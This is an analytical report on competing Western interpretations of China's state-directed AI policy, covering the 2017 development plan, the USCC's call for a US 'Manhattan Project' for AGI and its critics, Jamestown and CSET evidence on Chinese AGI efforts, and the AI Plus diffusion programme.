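# How Western analysts interpret China's state-directed AI drive

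## What China has announced and how its industrial campaigns work

China's government has treated artificial intelligence as a national priority since 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The state has since added investment funds, research bodies and a programme to build AI into the whole economy. Analysts in the United States and allied countries mostly agree on these facts but disagree about how to interpret them. Some see a centrally directed push to build human-level AI before anyone else. Others see an industrial policy for growth and self-reliance, or an attempt to gain a dominant position by getting Chinese AI widely adopted at home and abroad.

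Chinese leaders deliberate in private, so outsiders have to judge whether the mobilisation is a bid for dominance from published documents, from where money and chips go, and from what companies do. This evidence is easy to misread without some knowledge of how Chinese industrial campaigns normally run.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The Chinese phrase often translated as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean general-purpose AI. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

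### The announcements and the 2030 goal

- July 2017: The State Council publishes the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
- December 2017: The industry ministry issues a three-year AI action plan for 2018 to 2020.
- October 2019: The Communist Party's Central Committee calls for a "new whole-of-nation system" for core technologies.
- March 2023: The party announces a Central Science and Technology Commission to set national research priorities.
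- January 2025: State investors set up a 60 billion yuan national AI fund.
- April 2025: Xi Jinping calls for self-reliance in AI hardware and software at a meeting of the Politburo, the party's leadership body, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025).
- August 2025: The State Council sets out AI Plus, the programme for putting AI into every sector.
- March 2026: The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopts the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 at the close of its annual session, as Janes (2026) reported.

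Official attention to AI has grown over this period. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the new five-year plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. His count appears in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an expert forum from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. A word count measures emphasis but is little evidence of purpose.

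The 2017 plan is still the natural place to start for understanding the purpose of China's AI drive. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated it in full in *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'*. The plan has three dated steps, each with targets for China's technical standing and the size of its AI industry.

| By | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
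|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications all reach world-leading levels | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The plan's goal for 2030 is "making China the world's primary AI innovation center" and "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". This is an open ambition to lead the world in AI, but none of the plan's three steps includes a human-level machine. The planned uses range from farming, medicine and care for the elderly to courts, policing and national defence. The reasons given include slowing growth and an ageing population as well as international competition. The plan also acknowledges that China lacked major original results in basic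 theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

### How a campaign runs

A campaign begins with a broad directive from the central leadership. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. In the cover notice, it told every provincial government and ministry to "carefully implement" the plan. It put a committee of senior officials in charge of coordination and created an implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology. Officials were to break the goals into tasks, name a body responsible for each and assess progress every year. The State Council left largely open how they should reach the goals.

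Ministries then write their own versions for the institutions they supervise. The industry ministry took five months to produce its plan, which added concrete metrics for the period to 2020. Triolo and Kania (2018) translated it in *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*. The Education Ministry wrote a plan for universities and sent it to the provincial education departments. In the opening lines, the ministry describes the plan as "written specifically to implement" the State Council's notice, according to *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

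Provinces copy the centre's institutions as well as its language. Tai Ming Cheung, who studies Chinese defence technology at the University of California, San Diego, writes in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (2025) that more than ten provinces had set up their own versions of the party's new science commission by the middle of 2024. He adds that the provincial party secretary and the governor jointly head many of these commissions. Research had not usually ranked so high among provincial priorities.

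Local officials then start to compete. The central government wants some of this competition. Its 2017 plan provides for local trials, with successful methods to spread elsewhere, and cities including Shanghai and Shenzhen have opened state-backed AI laboratories and pilot zones. The competition also produces a good deal of waste. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet regional digitalisation targets and national performance indicators, often without regard for local grid capacity or actual demand. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for "orderly" construction of computing infrastructure, which Schaefer reads as central planners taking back the decision on where capacity goes.

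On paper, companies come last in the sequence, but in AI the large ones moved first. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily well before the government set any targets. A campaign changes what it costs a company to go its own way, and Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management gives several examples in the DigiChina forum. The Finance Ministry has proposed that purchasing agencies count domestic products as 20% cheaper when they compare bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The model developer Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the five-year plan was final, because public-sector contracts now more or less require it. On Sun's account, the state makes following its priorities the cheapest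 option rather than telling firms which models to build, and firms move before they are ordered to.

This makes it hard to infer what the leadership in Beijing intends from individual pieces of evidence. A new data centre in a poor province may be part of a national strategy, or it may be there because a local official had a target to meet. A company that repeats the phrases of the latest directive may believe them, or it may just want a contract.

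### The whole-nation system and its model

China also has a more tightly focused approach than the ordinary campaign, the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*, 举国体制), in which the state concentrates resources on one strategic goal. Xi called the ability to do this a "magic weapon" in a 2016 speech to scientists and engineers. The model is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the later name for the crash programme that produced China's atomic bomb in 1964, its hydrogen bomb in 1967 and its first satellite in 1970, along with the missiles to carry the bombs. The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026), an account of current Chinese defence research, still presents the programme as the most famous example of national mobilisation.

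The claim that Beijing runs AI in the same way depends on what the centre controlled in the 1960s, which included the choice of projects. China was poor, and Cheung notes that only a small number of projects of the highest security value received major funding. Planners were just as selective inside the programme. *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), a translation of an official Chinese history by the US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, recounts that after the Soviet Union withdrew its help, the nuclear ministry put everything into the production line for uranium-235 and temporarily stopped building the one for plutonium. The state also dropped nuclear submarines from its construction plans, partly to save people and materials for the bomb and the missiles.

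Very few people controlled the programme. From 1962, a Central Special Commission under Premier Zhou Enlai oversaw all its projects. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel describes the commission's work in *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, a book excerpt published by ThePrint. A special telephone line linked the test site to Zhou's office. The commission debated whether to test in October 1964 or the following spring, and Mao Zedong chose October. Zhou let only eight senior leaders know the timing. After the test succeeded, the leadership set a goal for each of the next three years: a bomb dropped from the air in 1965, a nuclear warhead on a missile in 1966, and a hydrogen bomb in 1967.

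The central government also assigned people and factories. It gathered researchers and engineers from every sector and region into one nuclear weapons institute in Beijing. A 1961 decision, now in the Wilson Center's digital archive, required planners to transfer several established factories to the nuclear ministry and designate others that would put its orders first. The state allocated these resources directly rather than through a market, and it was the only customer.

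Even this programme ran less smoothly than its reputation suggests. Senior officials disagreed in 1961 and 1962 about whether to continue it. The submarine reactor project, which leaders revived in 1965, stalled during the Cultural Revolution. Two years after work started, builders had finished only the earthworks for the main building and none of the 14 main laboratories. Construction got moving only after a special letter from the Central Military Commission and, later, help from army units.

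An AI effort that followed this pattern should leave visible evidence. Leaders would set deadlines for a few technical goals, and one body would have authority over all the teams. The state would assign researchers to the project and pay for most of it, and suppliers would serve it before other customers.

The "new" whole-nation system differs from this on paper. The official definition, which a party reform commission adopted in September 2022, keeps the focus on core technologies and bottlenecks but gives the market "the decisive role" in allocating resources. According to Chinese analysts cited by Cheung, a bomb-era project usually went to a single research organisation, whereas teams from different industries now compete for projects and use private as well as state money. The Chang'e 4 lunar mission, for instance, took research bids from outside the aerospace industry. The favoured form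 of organisation is the innovation consortium, an alliance of companies, universities and research institutes. State-owned enterprises lead the two dozen central consortia. Thousands more exist at provincial and lower levels, most of them loose groupings with commercial aims.

Analysts differ on how much central control survives in the new version. Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* describes the tighter control, with the party leadership defining the missions, ministries coordinating them, and political incentives bringing private firms, local governments and even venture capital into line. Cheung thinks the science commission of 2023 has brought the system almost back to its Cold War form, although he stresses that it oversees something far larger and more commercial than Zhou's commission did. The 2023 commission's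 director is Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. Beijing has not published a full list of the other members. Both accounts are persuasive about who sets priorities, but they offer much less on whether the leadership can tell an AI company what to train, and the comparison with the bomb depends on that.

The documents also apply this instrument more clearly to chips than to AI models. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, the chapter that invokes the whole-of-nation system promises "unconventional measures" for integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The next passage lists AI among the frontier sciences that are to get stronger research support. The central consortia that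 Cheung names work in areas such as carbon fibre and electronic components. He lists computing networks among their fields, but no consortium for building AI models.

### Three claims to keep apart

Western commentary often conflates the claims that China wants to lead in AI, that it wants to reach AGI first, and that the state runs the effort from the centre. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of them could be true without the others.

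China clearly wants to lead in AI, since its government has put the goal in writing with a date. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reports that Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, presented the 2017 plan as a step towards making the country a global leader in science and technology. The stated goal does not establish whether China seeks dominance, because a government might want first place for prosperity, for security or for leverage over its rivals. Strong wording is not conclusive either, since the US government's own AI plan, as Chorzempa points out, aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

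The claim that China wants AGI first is much narrower, because it concerns one technology and assumes that Beijing cares who builds it first. The 15th Five-Year Plan refers only to "exploring pathways towards general AI". Better evidence would be Beijing diverting scarce compute from other uses to train frontier models sooner.

The 2017 plan can support either side of the debate over central control. One of its basic principles praises the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", while the next, titled "Market-Dominant", leaves choices of technical direction to companies. RAND's analysts attribute most of the growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private firms and say that state support has helped.

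Liang Wenfeng, who runs the private AI company DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI, and he could pursue that goal without any instruction from Beijing. His ambitions are therefore not evidence that the Politburo shares them. Beijing could also direct chipmaking centrally just to escape US export controls, so proof that it commands the chip effort would not show that it is racing to AGI.

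## The view that Beijing is directing a national push for AGI

Some American analysts infer from China's ambition to lead in AI, its interest in AGI and the state's hold over industry that Beijing is directing a national effort to build AGI before the United States does. The best-known proposal based on this view came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The Jamestown Foundation (a Washington research institute) and a group at CSET have supplied more of the evidence. Each of them argues only part of the case, but their combined work forms a chain of four premises.

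1. China's leaders believe that AI will decide how powerful the country becomes. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a strategic lever in global technological competition. He returned to the subject there in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 model had persuaded many people that a Chinese company could get close to the frontier.
2. The party can make companies serve its goals, because the state controls much of the finance and computing infrastructure they depend on and decides which AI services may reach the public.
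3. State-funded institutes already do research under the name of AGI.
4. The first country to build AGI will gain a lead that others cannot easily close.

Anyone who accepts all four beliefs will probably conclude that the United States should hurry and should not wait for proof of a Chinese crash programme. That conclusion depends most on the belief in a lasting lead, which is about the technology rather than China. If coming second does little harm, it matters much less whether Beijing is racing.

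### The Commission's "Manhattan Project" for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This is the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of USCC's annual report for that year. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human ability in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is much more demanding than the usual definition.

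The commissioners asked that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. They gave no specific investment strategy, Tong reported for Reuters in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had put the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had both worked through contracts with industry. A programme run this way would look more like China's "new" whole-nation system than like its bomb programme.

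The chapter's evidence about China covers intentions, resources and results. On intentions, the Commission's staff described a tradition of state technology programmes going back to the atomic bomb. They also described how Google's AlphaGo program beat the top Chinese player of the board game Go in May 2017, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". The State Council published its AI plan two months later. On resources, the staff cited an estimate that China had put more than $150 billion of state-led investment into semiconductors since 2014, and an official target to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. They also described how the state controls what AI companies release. A company must pass a government security review, test its model on 20,000 to 70,000 questions, and submit a list of several thousand questions that the model will refuse to answer,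 about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party.

All of this supports the claim that China wants to lead in AI and stop depending on foreign chips. It is weak evidence of a directed push for AGI, and some of it is evidence against one. The Commission's staff counted about 50 Chinese companies developing AI models in June 2024 and quoted the head of Baidu, Robin Li, complaining that the country had too many models and was wasting scarce computing power on them. A state concentrating its resources on AGI would presumably have stopped that. The review of models lets the party block releases, but it doesn't let the party make companies build something. The staff also treated the censorship rules as a possible handicap for Chinese models and reported estimates that Chinese companies were one to two years behind American ones.

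### The "threadbare evidence" dispute

On the day the report came out, one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day in his newsletter, Obsolete, with *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, whose subtitle called the evidence "threadbare". He had searched the report's 793 pages and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages that recommend an American race to build it. Lovely asked why, if Helberg had solid evidence, it was not in the report. Helberg did not answer his request for comment.

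Lovely claimed only that the Commission had given no grounds for saying that China was rushing to build AGI, not that China definitely was not. He also thought the State Council's 2030 target for the core AI industry looked like ordinary industrial ambition, since it was only a little above a commercial forecast for the Chinese market and some forecasters expect AGI to multiply economic growth. This comparison is weaker than the rest of his case because it leaves out the same plan's target for related industries, which was ten times as large, and because officials who wanted AGI might still have written their targets in terms of industry size.

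He also pointed to technical mistakes. The Commission's staff referred to a nonexistent product, "ChatGPT-3", and called the company OpenAI "a closed model". The definition of AGI contradicted itself by describing a system as both "as good as" people and better than the sharpest of them at every task. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the text, but they are not evidence about what Beijing is doing.

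The closest thing to a reply was Kuiken's Axios interview, three months later and just after DeepSeek's breakthrough. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that "we are going to be surprised at how advanced China is" and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them in time, but he offered no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he went further in May 2025, telling a think-tank audience, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that he would worry more about American complacency than about too little regulation.

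This argument from caution has some force. A government that waits for certainty about a rival's secret work may find out too late, and few American analysts had expected DeepSeek. But the assumption also makes the view very hard to test, because someone who holds it will read a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Lovely compared the view to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that it had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. DeepSeek's model also fits Kuiken's picture poorly in one respect, because it came from a private company that published it for anyone to download.

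### What the Commission recommended next

A year later, the Commission did not openly repeat the call for an AGI programme in any of the ten main recommendations of USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025). One of the ten is classified, however, and may contain such a proposal. The public text gives only its subject, "U.S.-China advanced technology competition".

The national goal that the commissioners proposed in the 2025 report was for quantum computing, with a "Quantum First" target for 2030. For this recommendation, they presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had used the same reasoning, but here the commissioners labelled it as a presumption. On AI they concentrated on chips. They wanted the Commerce Department to require tracking technology in advanced chips and to let Chinese customers rent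 the most powerful ones through the cloud instead of buying them.

In 2026 the Commission's work moved towards data, deployment and supply chains. USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026), a staff paper, still includes the 2024 definition of AGI in its glossary. It argues that American controls on training chips may not prevent a Chinese advantage, because China's manufacturers generate industrial data as they use AI, and openly available models reduce the computing power this requires.

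A paper on China's data policy followed in August. The Chinese site Guancha (观察者网) covered it in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a hostile account of a Reuters story. According to that account, the Commission's staff argued that China was systematically collecting data from companies and the physical world that can't be scraped from the internet, and thought this might give China an edge in software for robots. A few weeks earlier, Kuiken had led the Commission's first delegation to China in seven years, and he complained that his hosts had not granted many of the meetings he asked for.

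The AI chapter in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is titled "Silicon to Sovereignty: China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights". The stack is the chain of products behind AI, from chips through software to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, describes the main AI proposals, neither of which is an AGI programme. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would need independent security assessments before Americans could use them in sensitive settings such as critical infrastructure. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers.

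The commissioners have not publicly withdrawn the 2024 recommendation or the claim behind it. But in 2026 they described a threat broader than a race to one technology, and they had more evidence for it.

### Jamestown's two pillars

Lovely complained that the Commission had said almost nothing about AGI in China. The Jamestown Foundation tried to fill that gap in 2025, soon after the State Council published the AI Plus programme. Its *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the party wants both AGI and applications, and regards each as a means to the other. It disputes the view of many commentators, who had read AI Plus as a sign that Beijing cared about applications and had little interest in AGI.

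In this account, Beijing's AI drive is a single project with two pillars. The first is frontier research, which is meant to give China general AI that no foreign government can cut off. The second is diffusion, the spread of AI through factories, services and public administration. Diffusion, on this reading, brings growth and commercial returns, which sustain the party's legitimacy and help justify spending on research. Better general models in turn make AI more useful wherever officials and companies deploy it. The state builds computing centres, pays for research and competitions, and sets standards for evaluation and safety, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products on a large scale.

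Jamestown supports the argument with quotations from party documents and a sequence of events. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), led by Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city issued measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore new routes to AGI. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions for "general AI" applications that December, and Anhui offered winners subsidies if they set up in the province. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. Shanghai published its own AGI programme in April 2025, the same month Xi addressed the Politburo. National ministries then brought general-purpose models into industrial policy,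 and AI Plus set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Jamestown's case is much better than the Commission's. It shows that state bodies at several levels have put money and institutions behind something they call AGI. It is less convincing on whether the national leadership directs these efforts, because much of the evidence is local and therefore a poor guide to Beijing's intentions. The competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were for applications, and *tongyong* in their titles can mean "general-purpose". Jamestown's evidence about the national leadership depends more on interpretation. It finds AGI ambitions in Xi's 2018 speech while acknowledging that he did not use the term, and it treats his 2025 remarks as a "tacit endorsement".

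The idea of two pillars is also hard to test, because if deployment counts as part of the AGI project, almost anything China does with AI will confirm that the project exists. Evidence could separate the two readings only where the aims conflict, for instance when officials must decide whether scarce advanced chips go to training frontier models or to running existing ones for hospitals and factories. Jamestown describes no such decision, since in its account the aims reinforce each other.

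Its one prediction that outsiders can check is that Beijing will soon set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of AI agents. The five-year plan of March 2026 goes no further on AGI itself than "exploring pathways".

### Wuhan and the embodied route to AGI

Jamestown's evidence is mostly about policy. The most detailed account of a state project being carried out is CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), which uses Chinese government notices, local newspapers and institute websites to study one inland city. William Hannas was previously the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China. The paper uses the usual definition of AGI.

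Some analysts who hold this view argue that Americans are watching the wrong approach to AGI. Western companies mostly try to reach AGI by training ever larger models on existing text and images. Some of China's leading state-funded researchers doubt this will be enough and have been working on embodiment (*jushen*, 具身), which means placing an AI system in a real or closely simulated environment and letting it learn from the results of its actions.

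In Zhu's approach at BIGAI, developers first give the system values, which are built-in preferences that guide what it learns and motivate it to explore. The system then acts in its surroundings, observes the results and adjusts, somewhat as a child does. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks", because a system that learns this way should need far fewer examples than a language model. If he is right, China's shortage of advanced chips would matter less, and American analysts who track only chips and large models could miss important progress.

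In Wuhan, this research consists of two projects in the same high-tech development zone. The first began in May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone's authorities announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" for the city's industry. A new institute, Wuhan AI Research, opened that December with plans for 200 researchers. Its main product is Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles several kinds of data, including text and images. The developers claim it has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

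The second project belongs to an institute that Peking University set up in the zone in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. Its staff are building what they call a large-scale social simulator. In October 2024 Zhu presented version 1.0, which combines data from individuals, groups and public services for "social governance through early warning and analysis". He said it could be used to monitor the movement of people through very large cities. Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at BIGAI, later described a society of millions of simulated people in which officials could test a policy and watch its long-term effects.

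Wuhan also has a good deal of computing power. The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which hosts Zidong Taichu, opened in 2021 with a capacity of 100 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). By September 2024 its capacity had reached 400 petaflops and it was serving about 300 companies. A supercomputing centre next door works mainly for fields such as aerospace, gene sequencing and national defence. Officials projected that all the city's networks would total 30,000 petaflops in 2025.

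These figures are small by the standards of the big American developers. If the AI centre's 400 petaflops refer to the low-precision arithmetic normal in AI, they equal roughly 1,300 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a model from 2020. Those developers were by then building clusters with tens or even hundreds of thousands of newer chips, as USCC had noted. Wuhan's AI centre could train a respectable model and serve local firms, but it was not equipped to compete on scale. Hannas and colleagues would answer that embodiment does not depend on scale, so their case rests on whether embodiment works.

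The study documents institutes, buildings, named scientists, a working model and a first version of a simulator. It also shows that the people in charge say they are aiming for AGI. Several of its larger conclusions are inferences, and are often worded that way.

Hannas and colleagues write that the businesses and services using AI in Wuhan double as "grist" for a developing AGI, which learns from them and improves as people use it more. Zhu and his partners do hope for something like this. The study gives numbers of companies that use the computing centre, but it has no example of their activity feeding back into a model and no test showing that a system became more general as a result. The simulator also differs from the theory, because embodiment calls for a real environment and the simulator uses a virtual population instead.

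The study also infers that Beijing backs the project and plans to extend it. It cites the 2025 AGI research guide of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, as evidence of national backing. In the quoted passage, the foundation asks for realistic simulations driven by physical principles, but does not mention Wuhan or a simulated society. The evidence of a planned national rollout includes a line from the website of Wuhan AI Research about being based in Wuhan and "serving the whole country". This is weak evidence, because any Chinese institute that wants central funding would probably say something similar. The study makes a stronger case when it notes that Chinese programmes usually begin with local trials and that Wuhan has hosted such trials before. It makes the modest recommendation that the United States watch Wuhan closely, because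 Beijing can be expected to extend the project if it succeeds or looks promising.

The study opens with the bolder claim that DeepSeek's rise confirms a race between China and the United States to build AGI and that the Chinese government shares this goal. The accompanying note cites DeepSeek's description of itself on a model-sharing site and an earlier CSET paper on Chinese research institutes. Both are good evidence that Chinese organisations pursue AGI, but the view depends on the national government pursuing it too, which the authors assume here.

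### The first-mover argument and the companies' version

This would justify a Manhattan Project only if getting to AGI first brought a lasting advantage. USCC said in 2024 that a country that secures a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power in its favour for decades. Kuiken applied this principle to AGI, saying it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". Asked about the danger of losing control of such a system, he acknowledged the risks but said he would still rather the American government had it than the Chinese.

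The recommendation does not explain how AGI would produce a lasting lead. The usual explanation is that an AI able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement, so a lead of a few months could grow until nobody else could catch up. The argument is more plausible for AGI than for most technologies, but it depends on the leader improving faster than rivals can copy, steal or reinvent its work.

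The writer Gwern pressed this point in a comment that Lovely added to his article. If the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, he argued, other governments would know that it could be done, and Beijing, which may not have been racing before, would declare an emergency and start. He considered what Washington might do with its lead, including sabotage, air strikes, licensing the technology to Beijing and just enjoying the growth, and doubted that anyone calling for a race had chosen among these options. He also passed on the impressions of Steve Hsu, a physicist with a long record of hawkish views on China, who had recently met investors, officials and researchers there. Hsu had found no Chinese Manhattan Project, and a quiet confidence that China could catch up a few years later and earn more from the technology. His trip took place before DeepSeek's R1, and his contacts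 may not have known of any secret work, but his account is first-hand, unlike most of the evidence on the other side.

American AI companies make a similar argument. In November 2024, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned a Washington think tank of a "compute gap" with China, a phrase that reminded Lovely of the missile gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that if democracies slowed their AI development too much, Chinese projects without that restraint would pull ahead.

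Amodei's claim assumes much less about China than the Commission's does. It requires only that capable Chinese developers keep working on AI, and a private company such as DeepSeek pursuing AGI for its own reasons would be enough. Evidence that Beijing does not direct its AI companies therefore would not refute Amodei's claim.

How far democracies could slow AI development before anyone overtook them depends on the size of the American lead. A US commission judged in its 2026 report that America's lead over China in available computing power was still significant, mainly because of export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). However, Chinese companies had been narrowing the gap by using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

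The view that Beijing is directing a national push for AGI weakens arguments against slowing down that assume Chinese projects will stay unrestrained. If the party can order its companies to race, it can also order them to stop, and its regulators already decide which AI services companies may release. That much control would make Beijing a more dangerous competitor than a collection of private laboratories, but also better able to keep an agreement to slow down.

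## The view that China is spreading AI through its economy, not racing to AGI

Many specialists in Chinese technology policy think Beijing treats AI as a tool for economic growth, more productive industry and less dependence on foreign suppliers, and is not racing to AGI. If they are right, Chinese officials care less about who builds the most capable model than about how many factories, hospitals and government offices use AI. The view had reached general American readers by September 2026, when *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described Chinese officials as "laser-focused" on domestic use that they could monitor and steer.

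The case for this view starts with China's economy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, the 2017 AI plan grew out of an existing economic strategy, as officials looked for new sources of growth and tried to move industry into more advanced products. This fits the plan's targets, which were far larger for related industries than for AI itself. Xi's current economic slogan, "new quality productive forces", means roughly that growth should come from better technology.

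Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. They added that the advisers saw current methods as a promising step but probably not enough to reach AGI, and that the top leaders had not made AGI a national target. If the government accepts this advice, it has good reason to spend on what AI can already do.

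Chinese leaders also have a precedent in Internet Plus, a campaign they launched in 2015 to bring online services into traditional industries. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, argues that Beijing is taking the same approach, in which many local and private projects fail, some succeed and the economy grows. His Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan, who saw the campaign up close, believes it had a real effect, though he acknowledges in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that officials sometimes claim credit for what companies were doing anyway.

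### The AI Plus plan

The main evidence for this view is the AI Plus plan, which the State Council (2025) published on 26 August 2025. It covers six fields.

| Field | Examples of what officials should promote |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, shared datasets, AI in biomanufacturing and quantum research |
| Industry | AI in design, testing, production and services; smart farm machinery |
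| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, household robots |
| Livelihoods | Virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, care for the elderly, skills training |
| Governance | City management, disaster warning, public security, government paperwork |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a global governance system centred on the UN |

The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It wants China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

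It is very unclear what the percentages measure. The Chinese original refers to devices, agents "and other applications" (等应用), a phrase missing from CSET's English translation, and neither version gives a denominator. The rate could be a share of people, firms, sectors or devices on sale. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in China's official Science and Technology Daily, took the 2027 figure to mean adoption within the six fields, while Singer wrote of 90% of "wide swaths" of the economy. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese contacts with legal or policy backgrounds, and got varied answers. Most added that the text wasn't clear. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, found no official guidance on measurement.

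How hard the target is to meet depends on how it is defined. The State Council counts AI phones and connected cars as smart devices, so on a loose reading consumers could meet much of the target by replacing their phones. If 70% of factories had to run AI agents, the target would require an industrial transformation in two years. While it is unclear what counts, local officials can easily promise to meet the target early. In December 2025 Chongqing's city government promised to pass 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and 80% by 2027.

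Sheehan thinks the numbers are signals to officials and investors, and that they are nearly impossible to meet as written. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Western readers often mistake such ambitions for achievements.

Ministries have since written more concrete plans. The industry ministry and several other agencies issued one for manufacturing in January 2026, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. According to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026), an American Affairs essay on Chinese AI policy, the plan's numerical goals for 2027 include putting three to five general-purpose industrial models to work in factories and developing 1,000 industrial AI agents.

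Evidence of actual use is patchy. L'Antidiplomatico's *La scommessa di Pechino sull'"AI Plus"*, an admiring Italian account that relies on the party-owned Global Times, cites a Chinese industry ministry official who put the share of large manufacturers that had adopted AI at over 30% in late 2026. Adoption here could mean anything from using one chatbot to redesigning a production line. In schools, Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* (2026) found that nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities had binding plans for AI in education, and that Shanghai required at least 30 hours of teaching on AI skills a year in each grade. It also found little agreement on what AI literacy meant or how to measure it.

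The AI Plus plan gives little space to frontier research. One of the eight supporting measures that follow the six fields concerns the models themselves, and it is four sentences long. It calls for work on basic theory, new model architectures and more efficient training, and for "multi-path technology exploration", which means backing several technical approaches at once. Another measure calls for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which developers need to train frontier models. But the same measure also calls for computing power that is cheap, easy to use and accessible to all, a goal that would suit a public utility better than a crash programme.

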